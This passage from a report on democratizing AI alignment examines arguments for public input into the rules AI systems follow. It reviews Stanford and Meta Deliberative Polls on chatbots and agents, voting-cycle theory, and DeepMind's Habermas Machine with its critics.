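All these exercises rest on the assumption that asking the public makes an AI's rules more legitimate. Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, doubt that anyone has yet shown this. They separate which rules an AI should follow from how to make it follow them. Constitutional AI addresses only the second, and it works equally well with a constitution written by philosophers, so the case for consulting the public has to rest on something else.

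Reasonable people disagree about right and wrong, and developers cannot justify imposing their rules by proving them correct. Supporters of public input therefore hope that a fair procedure will provide a political justification instead.

One version of the argument is that the public will choose better rules. Under Condorcet's jury theorem, if each voter is more likely to be right than wrong and they judge independently, a majority vote in a large group is almost certain to be right. With 101 voters who are each right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 98% of the time. Steingrüber and Baum reply that a panel of experts could use the same theorem. The theorem also assumes that a correct answer exists, which fits poorly with the uncertainty that led people to consult the public. The moral graph has an additional problem with independence, because participants who read the same persuasive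 story may all make the same mistake.

The other version is that public input stops some people from wrongly imposing their rules on others. Steingrüber and Baum think supporters do better to frame this in terms of coercion than authority, because an AI system can restrict people without giving them orders. If an AI assistant refuses to order meat because of rules that its user rejects, its developers are restricting what the user can do. Steingrüber and Baum argue that supporters must show that an AI's rules can coerce people, that this coercion would be unjustified, that public input would justify it, and that experts could not prevent it in some other way.

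Each is open to question. A user who can easily buy meat elsewhere, or switch to another assistant, is no more coerced than a customer of a vegan supermarket. This suggests that coercion could be avoided without a public vote, by making sure people can choose among AI systems with different rules. The hospital's patients have less choice, since someone admitted in an emergency can hardly shop around for a system that errs less often.

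One problem with the claim that public input justifies coercion is that any procedure depends on rules that someone had to choose first, such as giving everyone an equal vote, and some of the people affected may reasonably reject those rules. In the Anthropic experiment, the researchers chose who could take part, which statements to start with and how many to keep. People who disagree deeply may also agree on very little. If developers then add detail to make the rules usable, they are again imposing something that the public did not approve. The 75 principles are an example, because the model had to settle whatever the votes left open.

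Supporters have some answers. Huang and colleagues appeal to the philosopher Iason Gabriel's view that people who disagree about principles may still accept the result of a fair process, and they point out that every participant had an equal chance to vote and comment. Klingefjord and colleagues can cite the 89% of participants who thought the moral graph had placed their value fairly. Both answers apply better to the people who took part than to the millions who would use the chatbot. Huang and colleagues do not claim that their participants expressed the will of the American public.

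Steingrüber and Baum suggest how supporters could answer objections. One objection is that people who are uncertain about morality cannot be sure that coercion is wrong. Supporters could reply that people may be confident about coercion while remaining unsure about much else. Steingrüber and Baum favour combining public input with expert judgment, along with safeguards against any single AI system becoming unavoidable. In one arrangement they mention, members of the public would identify the reasons that bear on a decision, and experts would add any that were missing or veto some of them. They leave the exact division of tasks to later research.

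## Public forums that discuss AI before they are polled

Participants in a Deliberative Poll can answer one another, unlike those in the Anthropic vote and the moral graph experiment. James Fishkin, an American political scientist, developed the method in the late 1980s to find out what people would think about an issue after learning about and discussing it. He and his colleagues survey a sample of the public, let them read, talk and question experts, and then survey them again. According to Democracy Technologies, a news site, organisers have since used the method in more than 50 countries and jurisdictions. Fishkin now directs the Deliberative Democracy Lab at Stanford University, which has held several Deliberative Polls on AI, starting with one for Meta, Facebook's owner.

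### A weekend on chatbots

The first of these forums took place over a weekend in October 2023 and was about how chatbots should treat their users. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) reports 1,545 participants: 336 in Brazil, 402 in Germany, 414 in Spain and 393 in the United States. Meta picked the countries, and each held separate discussions in its own language.

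The polling firm YouGov surveyed about 4,000 people in each country, and about a third said they would like to join a discussion. The organisers invited most of these people and put the rest in a control group, whose members were asked to answer both surveys but got no briefing and joined no discussion. About 39% of those invited turned up. In the control group, 74% completed the second survey, which left 1,108 people for comparison.

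The participants received background papers, checked by an advisory committee, with arguments for and against 38 proposals. They then met by video in small groups. Software moderated the meetings by keeping the queue of speakers, prompting people who had not spoken, stepping in when someone was uncivil and moving the group on to the next proposal. Each group also wrote questions for panels of experts who disagreed with one another. After the weekend, everyone took the survey again.

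Participants argue in small groups, and the surveys aggregate their opinions. Nobody bargains, because participants have nothing to trade and no threat to make.

### Which opinions moved

Participants rated most proposals from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly support). Chang and colleagues estimated the forum's effect by subtracting the change in the control group's average rating from the change in the participants' average rating. The clearest example is a proposal that chatbots should use people's past conversations to improve the service, even without telling them.

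| Country | Participants' change | Controls' change | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | −1.06 | +0.09 | −1.15 |
| Germany | −0.91 | −0.45 | −0.46 |
| Spain | −0.70 | −0.21 | −0.49 |
| United States | −0.97 | −0.37 | −0.60 |

The difference is statistically significant everywhere except Germany. In the United States, the share of participants opposed to the proposal rose from 36% to 52%. Support grew for a version in which users know about the practice and can see and delete their history.

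American controls also turned against the first proposal, although nobody had briefed them, perhaps because of something in the news or because the first survey had made them think about the issue. German participants became much more hostile to chatbots that seem as human as possible without telling the user, with support falling by 0.69. But support also fell by 0.50 among German controls, so most of the change happened without the forum, and the remaining difference is too small to distinguish from chance.

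Chang and colleagues made 144 such comparisons across 36 proposals in four countries. Thirty were statistically significant (11 in Spain, eight in Germany, seven in Brazil and four in the United States). If the forum had had no effect, chance would have produced about seven. So the forum changed opinions, but on most proposals the change was too small to detect.

Opinions were among the steadiest on using a chatbot for help with a human relationship, as long as the other person knows. The forum moved the average by less than 0.2 in every country. The Stanford lab counts such results as findings too, because participants kept their view after hearing the case against it.

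After discussion, opinions sometimes moved in opposite directions in different countries. The share of participants who wanted humanlike chatbots rose from 38% to 54% in Spain, while the share who did not want them rose from 37% to 45% in Germany.

The percentages need careful reading because many people began with no opinion. German support for letting informed users have any relationship they like with a chatbot, including a romantic one, rose from 26% to 37%, while opposition stayed at about 50%. The share who said "don't know" or placed themselves in the middle fell by a similar amount. The German participants had also started well below the German controls on this question, at 3.8 against 4.8 on the ten-point scale, so some of the rise may be an unusual group moving back towards the average.

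### Later forums and what companies did with them

Meta and Stanford held another forum in October 2024. Stanford's Freeman Spogli Institute's *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI* reports about 900 participants in India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey, and about 1,000 controls. The subject had shifted to AI agents, which carry out tasks for people as well as answering them. Participants discussed how agents should personalise what they do and interact with users, according to Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis [April 2025]* (2025).

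Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes an October 2025 poll on Colorado's AI Act, which regulates algorithms that make decisions about people. The poll had 202 participants from across the country and 52 from Colorado, and again used control groups. The Colorado sample is so small that, even if it were perfectly random, a result near 50% would have a margin of error of about 14 points.

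The most recent completed forum on company products took place in November 2025, with 503 people in the United States and India. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* lists Cohere, Meta, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft as partners. Participants were comfortable with agents doing low-risk tasks and wary of medical and financial ones, but they became more open to these riskier uses if the agent protected privacy or had to ask for approval before the final step. They wanted agents to ask users about their cultural norms. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* adds that they preferred this to agents guessing from location or language. The lab planned a larger forum with more companies for 2026.

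It is harder to find out what the companies changed. Meta said in *Leading the Way in Governance Innovation With Community Forums on AI* (2024) that the 2023 forum would complement the advice it gets from experts and others when it develops policy. Its page on the 2025 forum, updated in March 2026, calls public consultation an important step but names no product or policy that changed as a result. Joelle Pineau, Cohere's chief AI officer, said that the participants' views underlined the importance of the company's "key focus areas", which implies that they agreed with what Cohere was already doing. The companies may have made changes without announcing them, but outsiders cannot check.

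The agenda also limits what a forum can achieve. All the topics in 2023 concerned how a chatbot should behave once people are using it, including what it may remember and whether it may flirt. Nobody asked participants whether a company should release a particular system, or what the company should have to prove first.

California's state government runs Engaged California, a programme in which more than 900 people affected by the 2025 Los Angeles fires weighed 19 options for recovery and agreed on an action plan. One of the organisers wrote in the Los Angeles Times' *Can California's new online platform help rebuild democracy?* (2026) that the plan is now visibly influencing decisions about burying power lines and speeding up permits, though this is not an independent assessment. The programme's next subject was the economic effects of AI, with video discussions among a representative sample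 planned for June 2026.

### A vote that goes in circles

Even if no company acted on a forum, a change in people's preferences could matter to any vote held afterwards. Suppose a country has to decide how developers may release a powerful AI model. Under an open policy, anyone may download it. Under a staged policy, a few testers get it first and others follow if nothing goes wrong. Under a closed policy, it stays inside the company. The voters form three groups of equal size:

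- The first ranks the policies open, staged, closed.
- The second ranks them staged, closed, open.
- The third ranks them closed, open, staged.

Members of the third group would probably rather nobody had the model, but if the company shares it outside the company at all, they want everyone to be able to inspect it, including people the company would never choose as testers.

If the groups vote on each pair of policies, open beats staged with the votes of the first and third groups, staged beats closed with the votes of the first and second, and closed beats open with the votes of the second and third. Each policy loses to another by two to one, so no policy wins a majority against both of the others. This is a voting cycle, like the small one in the moral graph.

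When there is a cycle, whoever sets the order of the votes can choose the result. If the chair of a meeting puts open against staged first, open wins and then loses to closed. If she starts with staged against closed, staged wins and then loses to open. If she starts with closed against open, closed wins and then loses to staged. No voter has to change their mind or vote dishonestly for this to happen.

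Then the three groups talk. Someone points out that a company can halt a staged release when testers find a danger, but cannot recall a model that thousands of people have already downloaded. The third group still wants the model closed, but it now ranks staged release above open release.

| Vote | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Open against staged | Open wins | Staged wins |
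| Staged against closed | Staged wins | Staged wins |
| Closed against open | Closed wins | Closed wins |

After the discussion, staged release beats both alternatives, whatever order the chair chooses for the votes. Nobody's first choice has changed, so a poll that asked people only for their favourite policy would show the same three-way tie as before, and the discussion would seem to have achieved nothing.

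The cycle disappears because the new rankings are single-peaked. When the policies are arranged on a line from open to staged to closed, every voter now likes a policy less the further it lies from their favourite in either direction, as in the hospital's dispute over a single percentage. The third group's old ranking broke this pattern because it put both open and closed above staged. No other order of the policies would have made the old rankings single-peaked, since with three options that requires one option that nobody ranks last, and each policy was some group's last choice. The economist Duncan Black showed in the 1940s that when preferences are single-peaked, the middle voter's favourite beats every alternative.

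This works even if the groups agree on little. Staged release starts to win once just over half of the third group switches, or about one voter in six. About 83% of all voters then fit the line, up from 67%.

The 2023 forum asked participants how often a chatbot should remind people that it is not human. After discussion, 19% of American participants chose every reply, 37% periodic reminders, 39% a single notice at registration and 3% never. The notice had the most support, but if each person prefers options closer to their own favourite, periodic reminders would beat it by about 56 to 42 in a vote between the two, because people who want a reminder with every reply would back them. In Germany, where 49% chose the notice, it would win by about 52 to 47. The results for Brazil and Spain are too close to call.

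### Does discussion really straighten out preferences?

The release-policy example can also work in reverse. Voters might start with single-peaked rankings, and then someone argues that staged release gives a false sense of safety. If the third group is convinced, it moves staged release to the bottom of its ranking, which creates the cycle. Discussion can lead people to see a question the same way, but it can also reveal new sides to it, and only evidence can settle which effect is more common.

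In *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy*, List, Luskin and colleagues (2013) examined earlier Deliberative Polls, none of them about AI. For each poll they ordered the options along the line that fitted the largest share of participants' rankings, and compared this share before and after the discussion. The share tended to rise, and it rose more on questions that had received little public attention and among people who seemed to have got more out of the discussion. Agreement on the answer did not generally increase, so the rise was not a by-product of people coming to agree.

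Preferences moved only part of the way to single-peakedness, which lowers the risk of a cycle but does not remove it. The finding is also least reassuring on subjects where people already have strong opinions, and AI is rapidly becoming one of them. In 2023, nearly a quarter of American participants had no view on whether a chatbot with an entertaining personality should stick to its role. Fewer people are probably undecided on questions about jobs or dangerous models. Fishkin, who invented the method, also co-wrote the study.

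Participants may also come to place the policies along the same line because of the briefing paper, not because they reasoned well together. If the paper presents the policies as steps from open to closed, its readers learn to think of them that way. The vote will work better in either case, but the shared line is strong evidence of the discussion's value only if it came from good reasoning.

### What changes people's minds

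A Deliberative Poll combines several possible causes of change. Participants read a briefing, learn facts, hear from experts, listen to strangers and encounter moral arguments. Some of the 2023 participants also seem to have tried chatbots on their own, since the share of Americans among them who had used ChatGPT or something similar rose from 60% to 71%. The control group did none of the official activities, so comparing the groups gives the effect of the whole package and cannot show which part caused the change.

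Participants took a five-question test before and after the forums, and the results show some learning. The share who answered correctly on what it means for a chatbot to hallucinate, or make things up, rose by about 20 percentage points in Germany, 16 in Spain and the United States, and 7 in Brazil. Brazilians did slightly worse than before on a question about how chatbots work.

Goodin and Niemeyer (2003), in *When Does Deliberation Begin?*, tracked a small citizens' jury in Australia that considered the future of a road through a rainforest. They measured the jurors' attitudes at several points and found that most of the change came while the jurors were taking in information, before formal discussion started. They suggested that much deliberation happens inside a person's head. If so, this would be a problem for the theory of argument, and sending people briefing papers might achieve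 much of what a forum does for less money. However, the jurors were together during the information phase and could talk informally, and one jury can't support a general rule.

A Deliberative Poll in New Haven, Connecticut, provides stronger evidence because it included an experiment. Participants discussed two local questions, airport expansion and the sharing of tax revenue between towns (Farrar, Fishkin and colleagues, 2010, *Disaggregating Deliberation's Effects*). Half discussed the airport first, and the other half started with revenue sharing. At the halfway point, each question had one group that had discussed it and another that had only prepared for it, so comparing the two isolated the effect of the on-site discussions. Discussion had a slight effect on opinions about the airport, which people had been arguing about for years, and a much larger effect on opinions about revenue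 sharing, which few had thought about.

Reading and talking both seem to matter, and talking matters most when people have not yet made up their minds. The 2023 forum fits this fairly well. The question of what chatbots do with old conversations was new to many people, and opinions on it changed, but people probably already had settled views about honesty in romance.

Whether people respond to facts or to moral argument is harder to establish. Fishkin insists on the role of argument, writing that people in a true deliberation "do not just acquire information" but gain access to arguments for and against a proposal. Yet his best-known American event offers examples of people responding to facts. *Can deliberation save democracy?* (Bzdek, 2026) describes America in One Room, for which 523 people travelled to Dallas in 2019. Republican support for forcing undocumented immigrants to return home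 fell from 79% to 40%. Many of the Republicans had worried about unpaid taxes and crime, and they learned that undocumented immigrants pay substantial taxes and have low crime rates. Among Democrats, support for giving every newborn a government bond fell from 62% to 21% once they understood the cost.

On this account, people in both parties changed derived preferences. Landwehr, in *Rational Choice, Deliberative Democracy, And Preference Transformation*, points out that new facts can also change fairly general aims. Someone who buys vegetables for their vitamins will stop seeking out vitamins if she learns that vitamins are harmful. Landwehr also warns that the more general the preference a speaker changes, the harder it is for people to notice later that they were misled, because general aims don't lead to results they can check. This warning applies to any forum a company pays for.

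The 2023 results may reflect a moral conviction. Across very different topics, participants accepted a practice if the user knew about it and rejected it if not. But a person can object to secret data collection because it wrongs people or because they expect the data to leak. Organisers could distinguish these reasons by asking participants whether they would still object if they were sure no harm would follow. They could also have some members of the control group read the briefing without meeting. Chang and colleagues left the analysis of participants' reasons to later reports.

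### Who turns up

Elster feared that demanding forms of discussion would favour an elite with time and confidence. Deliberative Polls are partly a response to this, since the organisers approach a cross-section of the public instead of waiting for volunteers. In practice, this only partly solves the problem. YouGov draws on panels of people who have signed up to take surveys, and only 9% of those it interviewed in 2023 took part in the forum. About 65% of the German participants had the Abitur, the university entrance qualification, which only a minority of German adults hold.

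The organisers reply that YouGov weighted the answers by age, gender and education so that underrepresented people counted for more, and that the participants resembled the control group before the event. But the controls had also said they were interested in joining a discussion, so comparing the two groups provides no information about the two-thirds of people who were not interested.

Weighting can correct the final tally, but it can't add missing people to the conversation. Only about 11 of the 393 Americans had no more than primary education, so most small groups probably had nobody like them to raise a point that the others would have missed. Spain had about four such participants, so the comparisons Chang and colleagues report between them and everyone else mean very little.

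People with more education could also dominate the discussion among those who do attend. Luskin, Sood and colleagues (2022) tested for this in *Deliberative Distortions?*, which covers 21 Deliberative Polls and 2,601 combinations of a small group and an issue. If advantaged members dominated, a group's average opinion would shift towards the view those members started with. The study found no strong or regular shift of this kind and, if anything, a faint one in the opposite direction. This is good evidence about whether advantaged participants dominate the discussion, but it doesn't cover people who never attended, and Fishkin's own circle again did the research.

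### Too little discussion

Elster also thought that a little discussion might be worse than none if only some participants began to care about the common good and the others took advantage of them. America in One Room offers some evidence against this, at least for relations between citizens. Democrats and Republicans moved closer together on 22 of 26 highly partisan proposals, significantly on 19 of them, and each side moved toward the other's position on issues it cared about.

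In the AI forums, the imbalance is more likely to arise between the public and the companies. Participants spend a weekend weighing costs and benefits, including benefits to business, and often come out more accommodating. In 2023 the share who thought AI had a positive impact rose in every participating country, by nearly nine points in Spain. In 2025 people became more willing to accept high-risk agents with safeguards. The companies did not have to weigh anything in front of the participants or commit to a response. Discussion does not always help companies, since it also made participants tougher on the secret use of their conversations. But the public would be better protected if a company had to say in advance what result would make it change a product.

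In Snohomish County, Washington, 40 randomly chosen residents spent three weekends discussing how their local government should use AI. New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI* puts their combined time at more than 1,000 hours, or about 25 hours each. They approved 35 of more than 50 proposed recommendations. The three weekends gave them more time to look into details than a single weekend would have. But because this was a civic assembly and not a Deliberative Poll, members had to settle on recommendations together, which exposed them to the pressures towards agreement that worried Elster most.

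### Groupthink and polarisation

People who discuss something in a group may conform to the majority, which makes their opinions more alike. They may also push each other further in the direction they already lean, which the legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls group polarisation. Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie (2007) found both effects in *What Happened on Deliberation Day?*. They brought together about 60 people in Colorado, in groups from liberal Boulder and groups from conservative Colorado Springs, to discuss climate change, affirmative action and same-sex unions. After the discussions, the liberals were more liberal, the conservatives were more conservative, and opinions within each group were more alike.

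Fishkin replies that the Colorado discussions were a different kind of event. Those groups consisted largely of like-minded people and tried to reach a joint decision. A Deliberative Poll mixes people at random, gives them balanced briefings and a moderator, and does not ask them to decide anything together. Each person fills in the final survey alone, so nobody has to defend an unpopular answer. The large study by Luskin, Sood and colleagues supports him. Across the 21 polls, groups did not regularly become more extreme or more uniform, though opinions within a group showed faint tendencies to converge and to become more moderate.

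Both sides can be right. The Colorado experiment shows what happens when people talk mostly to those who agree with them, as a company's staff tend to do, and the polls show that organisers can largely prevent that effect.

The 2023 forum narrowed some differences of opinion and widened others. People who used chatbots and people who did not generally moved closer together. The gap between Brazilian men and women on whether chatbots should seem human grew from 7 points to 14. Germans under 25 moved away from older participants on offensive and humanlike chatbots, though there were only about 28 of them. After a weekend of discussion, 43% of American participants wanted humanlike chatbots and 39% did not. Elster might have found this remaining disagreement reassuring, since he trusted a decision more when some people had voted against it.

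None of these tests can detect an error that every group shares. All the participants in a country read the same briefing and heard the same experts, so a slant in the material would push all the groups in the same direction. The control group would not help, because its members never saw the material. Organisers rely instead on outsiders to check for balance. In 2025 these included the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, and academics in India. Some of the people who vetted the briefings then sat on the expert panels. Spaniards and Germans moved in opposite directions on humanlike chatbots, which suggests that the 2023 material did not simply determine people's opinions. Organisers could check more directly by having a company's critics write one briefing and its supporters another, giving each to half of the groups, and seeing whether the two halves still reached similar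 opinions.

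## The Habermas Machine and its AI-written statements

A Deliberative Poll needs moderators, expert panels and a free weekend, and each participant still hears mostly from the few people in their own small group. Researchers at Google DeepMind built a system that needs no meeting. People write down their views on a question, a language model drafts a statement for the whole group, and they critique the draft. The researchers named the system the Habermas Machine because Habermas proposed that rational people who deliberate under ideal conditions will come to agree.

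*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) describes experiments with 5,734 people in the United Kingdom. Critics dispute the name "Habermas Machine" because the participants never speak to one another and the system picks each statement by election.

### How the system writes a statement

The researchers put people in groups of about five and gave each group a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. Each person had five minutes to write an opinion in private. The opinions averaged 65 words and usually included a reason.

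A language model then wrote 16 candidate statements, each meant to express what the group had in common. A smaller model read each member's opinion and scored every candidate for that person to predict their ranking. If one candidate scores a point higher than another, the predicted chance that the person prefers it is e/(1 + e), or about 73%, and a two-point lead raises the chance to about 88%. The researchers had trained both models on earlier rounds, in which 2,473 people discussed questions and judged statements.

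The system used the predicted rankings as ballots in a simulated election. It counted them by the Schulze method, under which a statement wins if it beats every other one head to head. If no statement does because the results form a cycle, the method compares the strength of the victories. Exact copies of a statement don't split its vote, which is useful when a language model writes all the candidates.

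After several simulated elections, the real members rated and ranked the winning statements, and the Schulze method picked one of them. Each member wrote a private critique of it. The system used the critiques, the original opinions and the first winner to write revised statements, which the members also ranked. Finally, they chose between the first winner and the revised one. The process took about 15 minutes per question.

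The Habermas Machine combines people's wishes twice in each round, first as predictions and then as real rankings. According to *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, tests that removed parts of the system showed that the simulated election, which counts as aggregation under this report's definitions, did most to win people's endorsement.

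### Human mediators and critiques

To compare the machine with people, Tessler and colleagues recruited 75 groups of six and chose one member of each group at random to be its mediator. The mediators received training and a bonus for every statement that the group preferred to the machine's. Participants preferred the machine's statement to the mediator's 56% of the time, though professional mediators might have done better. Neither the machine nor the mediators used critiques in this test.

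The machine's statements were also longer, at 126 words on average against 105, but people still endorsed them more strongly after the researchers adjusted for length. A separate group of 155 raters found them clearer, more informative and less likely to express the writer's own opinion. These raters saw no significant difference in whether the statements summarised the opinions fairly or included the minority's view. The paper's abstract nevertheless lists "perceived fairness" among the qualities they rated higher, which is true only in the sense that the machine's statements seemed less opinionated.

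The researchers put more weight on the machine's speed than on outperforming human mediators. It takes seconds to do what takes a person several minutes.

Critiques improved the statements. In three further experiments with 1,692 participants in total, people preferred the revised statement to the first winner between 64% and 68% of the time. They might have preferred it only because they had worked on it, so the researchers had another 245 people write critiques and then judge statements from two versions of the machine, one of which did not receive their critiques. Participants preferred the statements that took their critiques into account. This is good evidence that people's objections changed the text in ways the group approved of.

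### Did anyone change their mind?

Participants rated their position on each question before and after the session. Tessler and colleagues measured a group's agreement as the percentage-point gap between the two sides. A three-to-two split scores 20 points, and a four-to-one split scores 60. Agreement rose by about eight points on average. In a group of five, one person switching from the minority to the majority adds 40 points, so the average rise is equivalent to one such switch in every five discussions. In the first of the three experiments, the share of unanimous groups rose from 23% to 39%.

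Participants reported no change in their views in 60% of rounds and a shift towards the group's opinion in 30%. Even so, in two-thirds of rounds they said the final group statement expressed their current view better than the opinion they had written.

When 372 people rated one another's opinions without group statements, agreement did not change, so reading other people's opinions was not enough to increase it. The researchers also found similar convergence in rounds where participants had preferred a human mediator's statement to the machine's, which suggests that the mediated text matters more than who writes it.

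Participants may have moved towards one another's positions for at least two reasons. A good statement may show people that the other side's concerns are compatible with their own, which is roughly what defenders of deliberation hope for. But some people may move towards a statement simply because it is presented as the group's opinion, as Elster feared. People who endorsed the final statement more strongly moved further towards the others' starting positions, but both explanations predict this. In surveys, participants almost never reported unwanted pressure to adopt a view, though people who conform don't always notice it. Showing some participants the same statement labelled as one stranger's opinion could help distinguish the two explanations.

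### The citizens' assembly

Most participants came from an online platform that pays people to take part in studies. For a stricter test, Tessler and colleagues worked with the Sortition Foundation, which recruits people for citizens' assemblies, to find a group of 200 that matched the UK population by age, gender, ethnicity, region and socioeconomic status. They met online for an hour a week for three weeks in 2023, and every group discussed the same nine questions.

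Opinions moved in a consistent direction on five questions:

| Position | Agreed before | Agreed after |
|---|---|---|
| Try to reduce the number of people in prison | 60% | 75% |
| Make it easier for asylum seekers to enter the UK | 39% | 51% |
| Encourage national pride | 42% | 57% |
| Raise the minimum wage | 77% | 85% |
| Reach net zero emissions | 75% | 80% |

The researchers describe the evidence for the last three as marginal. Opinions on Brexit did not change. Opposition to free childcare from birth rose from 33% to 41%, but the change in ratings was too small to rule out chance.

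The machine probably did not simply push everyone leftwards, because support for encouraging national pride rose too. Tessler and colleagues also tested whether groups moved towards whichever side the statements favoured, and found no significant link. But their estimate was positive and too imprecise to rule out a modest biasing effect.

The assembly also lacked the factual presentations and the chance to question experts that help make other public forums informative. The paper reports no comparison group that answered the nine questions without discussing them. Participants gave their final ratings straight after each session, so nobody knows whether the shifts lasted.

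### What happens to a minority

To measure how much a minority's opinions influenced the text, the researchers used software to place every opinion and statement on a line between a plain yes and a plain no, then estimated how much of the statement's position came from each side. Minorities made up 29% of divided groups on average. Their opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements and 0.36 in the revised ones. If the majority were at +1 on the line and the minority at −1, the revision would move the statement from 0.42 to 0.28, still leaning towards the majority but less strongly.

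This measure shows which way a text leans, but not whether it contains the minority's reasons. It is also rough, since an opinion's place on the line explained only about 41% of the variation in how people rated their own positions. Although the minority gained influence over the text, the majority grew more often, in 29% to 32% of rounds, compared with 20% to 26% for the minority.

An average can also hide groups in which the minority had no influence. Chooi, Gölz and colleagues (2026) argue in *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* that the Schulze method allows this because it lets a bare majority override everyone else. Suppose three hospital managers and two nurses rank ten statements. The managers put "the system may act without review" first and the nurses put it last. It beats every other statement by three votes to two, so it wins.

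Chooi and colleagues propose a different test, the proportional veto core, which the economist Hervé Moulin introduced in the early 1980s. A group can block a statement if all its members prefer enough of the alternatives, and larger groups need fewer alternatives. Two people out of five, or 40%, can block a statement if they both prefer more than 60% of the statements to it. The nurses prefer all nine others to the managers' favourite, so they can block it. If the nurses agree on their whole ranking, they can block the three statements they like least. The managers need only prefer more than 40% of the statements, so they can block their bottom five. That leaves at least two statements that neither group can block.

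In the simplest form of one method for finding such a statement, 99 people take turns striking the statement they like least from a list of 100, and the last one left is the result. Because a language model can write any number of statements, Chooi and colleagues extended the method to work with samples of statements and people, allowing a small error. Each halving of that error takes about four times as many statements and questions.

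They then compared selection methods using preferences that ChatGPT generated for imaginary people. The Schulze method and simple plurality voting sometimes chose statements that sizeable groups would have blocked. Asking language models directly for common ground worked better, but not as well as the sampling method when the models hadn't been tuned to the population. These results reveal weaknesses in the voting rules, but not how often real people would run into them.

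The veto test also depends on which statements the model tends to write. If 99 of every 100 drafts are neutral and one insults a minority, a small group can block the insult because its members prefer the other 99. If the model wrote insults half the time, only a much larger group could block them. Whoever chooses the model therefore helps decide how much protection a minority gets.

Another approach, Fish and others' generative social choice, uses a language model to help find a short list of statements, rather than a single one, that together represent the population in proportion. With five statements for 100 people, a like-minded group of 20 should get one that represents its view. This guarantees representation for minorities, but no single statement has to be common ground. At the hospital, the managers' view and the patients' view would appear side by side, and someone would still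 have to decide between them.

Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), in *Position*, report that ordinary AI summaries often underrepresent minority views, citing 2025 work by Zhu and others, and that the texts used to train language models do too. They give no figures, but their warning is credible because they support using AI to help more people deliberate. The warning doesn't contradict the Habermas Machine's results. The machine's designers trained it on people's judgements and let the minority object to the draft, whereas a system that only summarises gives people no chance to vote on the text or object to it.

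The problem could return if organisers use the machine with large crowds. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation* suggests dividing 1,000 people into 100 tables of ten, finding common ground at each table, and then combining the tables' statements in stages. People could check the text at every stage. But if 30% of the crowd holds a minority view and the organisers spread them evenly, each table will have three of them, too few for a majority. The later stages would then work from 100 statements that had all passed a majority vote, and the minority's view could fade a little at each stage.

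### Whether this is deliberation

Palomo Hernández, in *Towards Automating Deliberation*, argues that the machine has little to do with the philosopher it is named after. Participants write twice and evaluate twice for each question, always alone, and never have to defend an opinion to someone who disagrees. In his view, the system treats people's preferences as already formed and calculates which text will satisfy the group.

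Palomo Hernández also thinks the designers misunderstood Habermas's view of agreement, which is that people who argue must be open to agreeing but do not have to succeed. He cites a 2022 article in which Habermas called consensus "unattainable" and held that any decision remains open to challenge. The machine always returns a winning statement, so a round cannot end by finding that the two sides are irreconcilable.

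Some of these criticisms are too strong. Palomo Hernández's objection that the machine maximises approval across the group applies to a 2022 predecessor, which added up predicted approval scores. The 2024 version counts rankings instead, partly because it is hard to compare how strongly two people feel. He also objects that a language model wrote the discussion questions, though he accepts that participants could choose their own. In about a third of rounds, participants said their view had changed, so their preferences were not simply fixed inputs. A winning statement can also record that the group is divided. Tessler and colleagues suggest that people may endorse a statement because they think the process was fair, even if they disagree with parts of it.

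Henrik Skaug Sætra, who studies the ethics of technology, argues in *Computation and Deliberation* (Communications of the ACM) that people come to understand each other's values through disagreements and emotional reactions, so a system that removes this friction removes much of the benefit of deliberation. He notes that the researchers did not measure whether participants came to respect or trust one another. He also worries that people who see the machine as neutral will examine its statements less critically.

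The essay that defends the machine concedes that private mediation may build less trust and empathy than a face-to-face meeting. But it points out that people may speak more honestly when nobody can judge them, and that face-to-face meetings also have a drawback, since they leave out most of the people their decisions affect.

The reasons in the Habermas Machine's statements are harder to reconcile with Habermas, who expected speakers to defend the reasons they give. These reasons come from the participants, an improvement on the moral graph, where GPT-4 invented them. But readers do not know who gave a reason and cannot question that person. They can object, and the next draft may change, but nobody tells them why their objection succeeded or failed. The nearest human equivalent is a committee whose members send comments on a draft to a secretary and never meet. Such a committee can reach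 a well-considered text, but its members would learn more from one another if the secretary circulated the objections along with the answers to them.

### Different values and too little time

The machine is a useful test of two of Elster's objections to relying on discussion. One is that people may differ over ultimate values.

The experiments give him some support. About 60% of groups in the first experiment ended with some members still neutral or on the other side, and views on Brexit, an entrenched subject, did not move. The groups could still endorse a common statement because the machine doesn't require them to share the values behind it. At the hospital, it might propose that the AI system handle routine decisions alone and that a named person answer every complaint. Managers could endorse this to save money, and patients could endorse it because they feel entitled to an explanation.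 A manager who wants 60% of decisions to go unreviewed and a nurse who wants 20% could both accept the statement because it sets no percentage.

In Habermas's terms, this would be a compromise rather than a successful argument, because the parties have different reasons. The experiments measured how strongly people endorsed the statements but not why, so they cannot show how often the machine produced compromises and how often it produced successful arguments. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation* sets a more modest goal. It describes common ground as claims that people accept for the purposes of a conversation, without necessarily believing them deeply. A statement could record that the group agrees on one point and disagrees on another, and leave the disagreement to a vote or a negotiation. Elster's objection does not apply to this use, because nobody expects the statement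 to settle the question of values.

Elster also objects that time runs out, so discussion can only supplement aggregation. Defenders of discussion can accept this and still say that some discussion before a vote improves the result.

The Habermas Machine speeds up drafting, but every stage still ends with a vote. This follows the pattern Elster described, in which people talk and then vote on what remains in dispute. The machine's votes also select the text that people criticise next, so the voting rule affects the discussion as well as the decision. Elster did not discuss this use of voting.

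A language model may be able to read 1,000 opinions at once, but a participant with 15 minutes cannot, and must trust that the statement reflects them. A small group can check a statement against five short paragraphs, but in a group of 1,000, hardly anyone would notice if the model made up an opinion or left one out.

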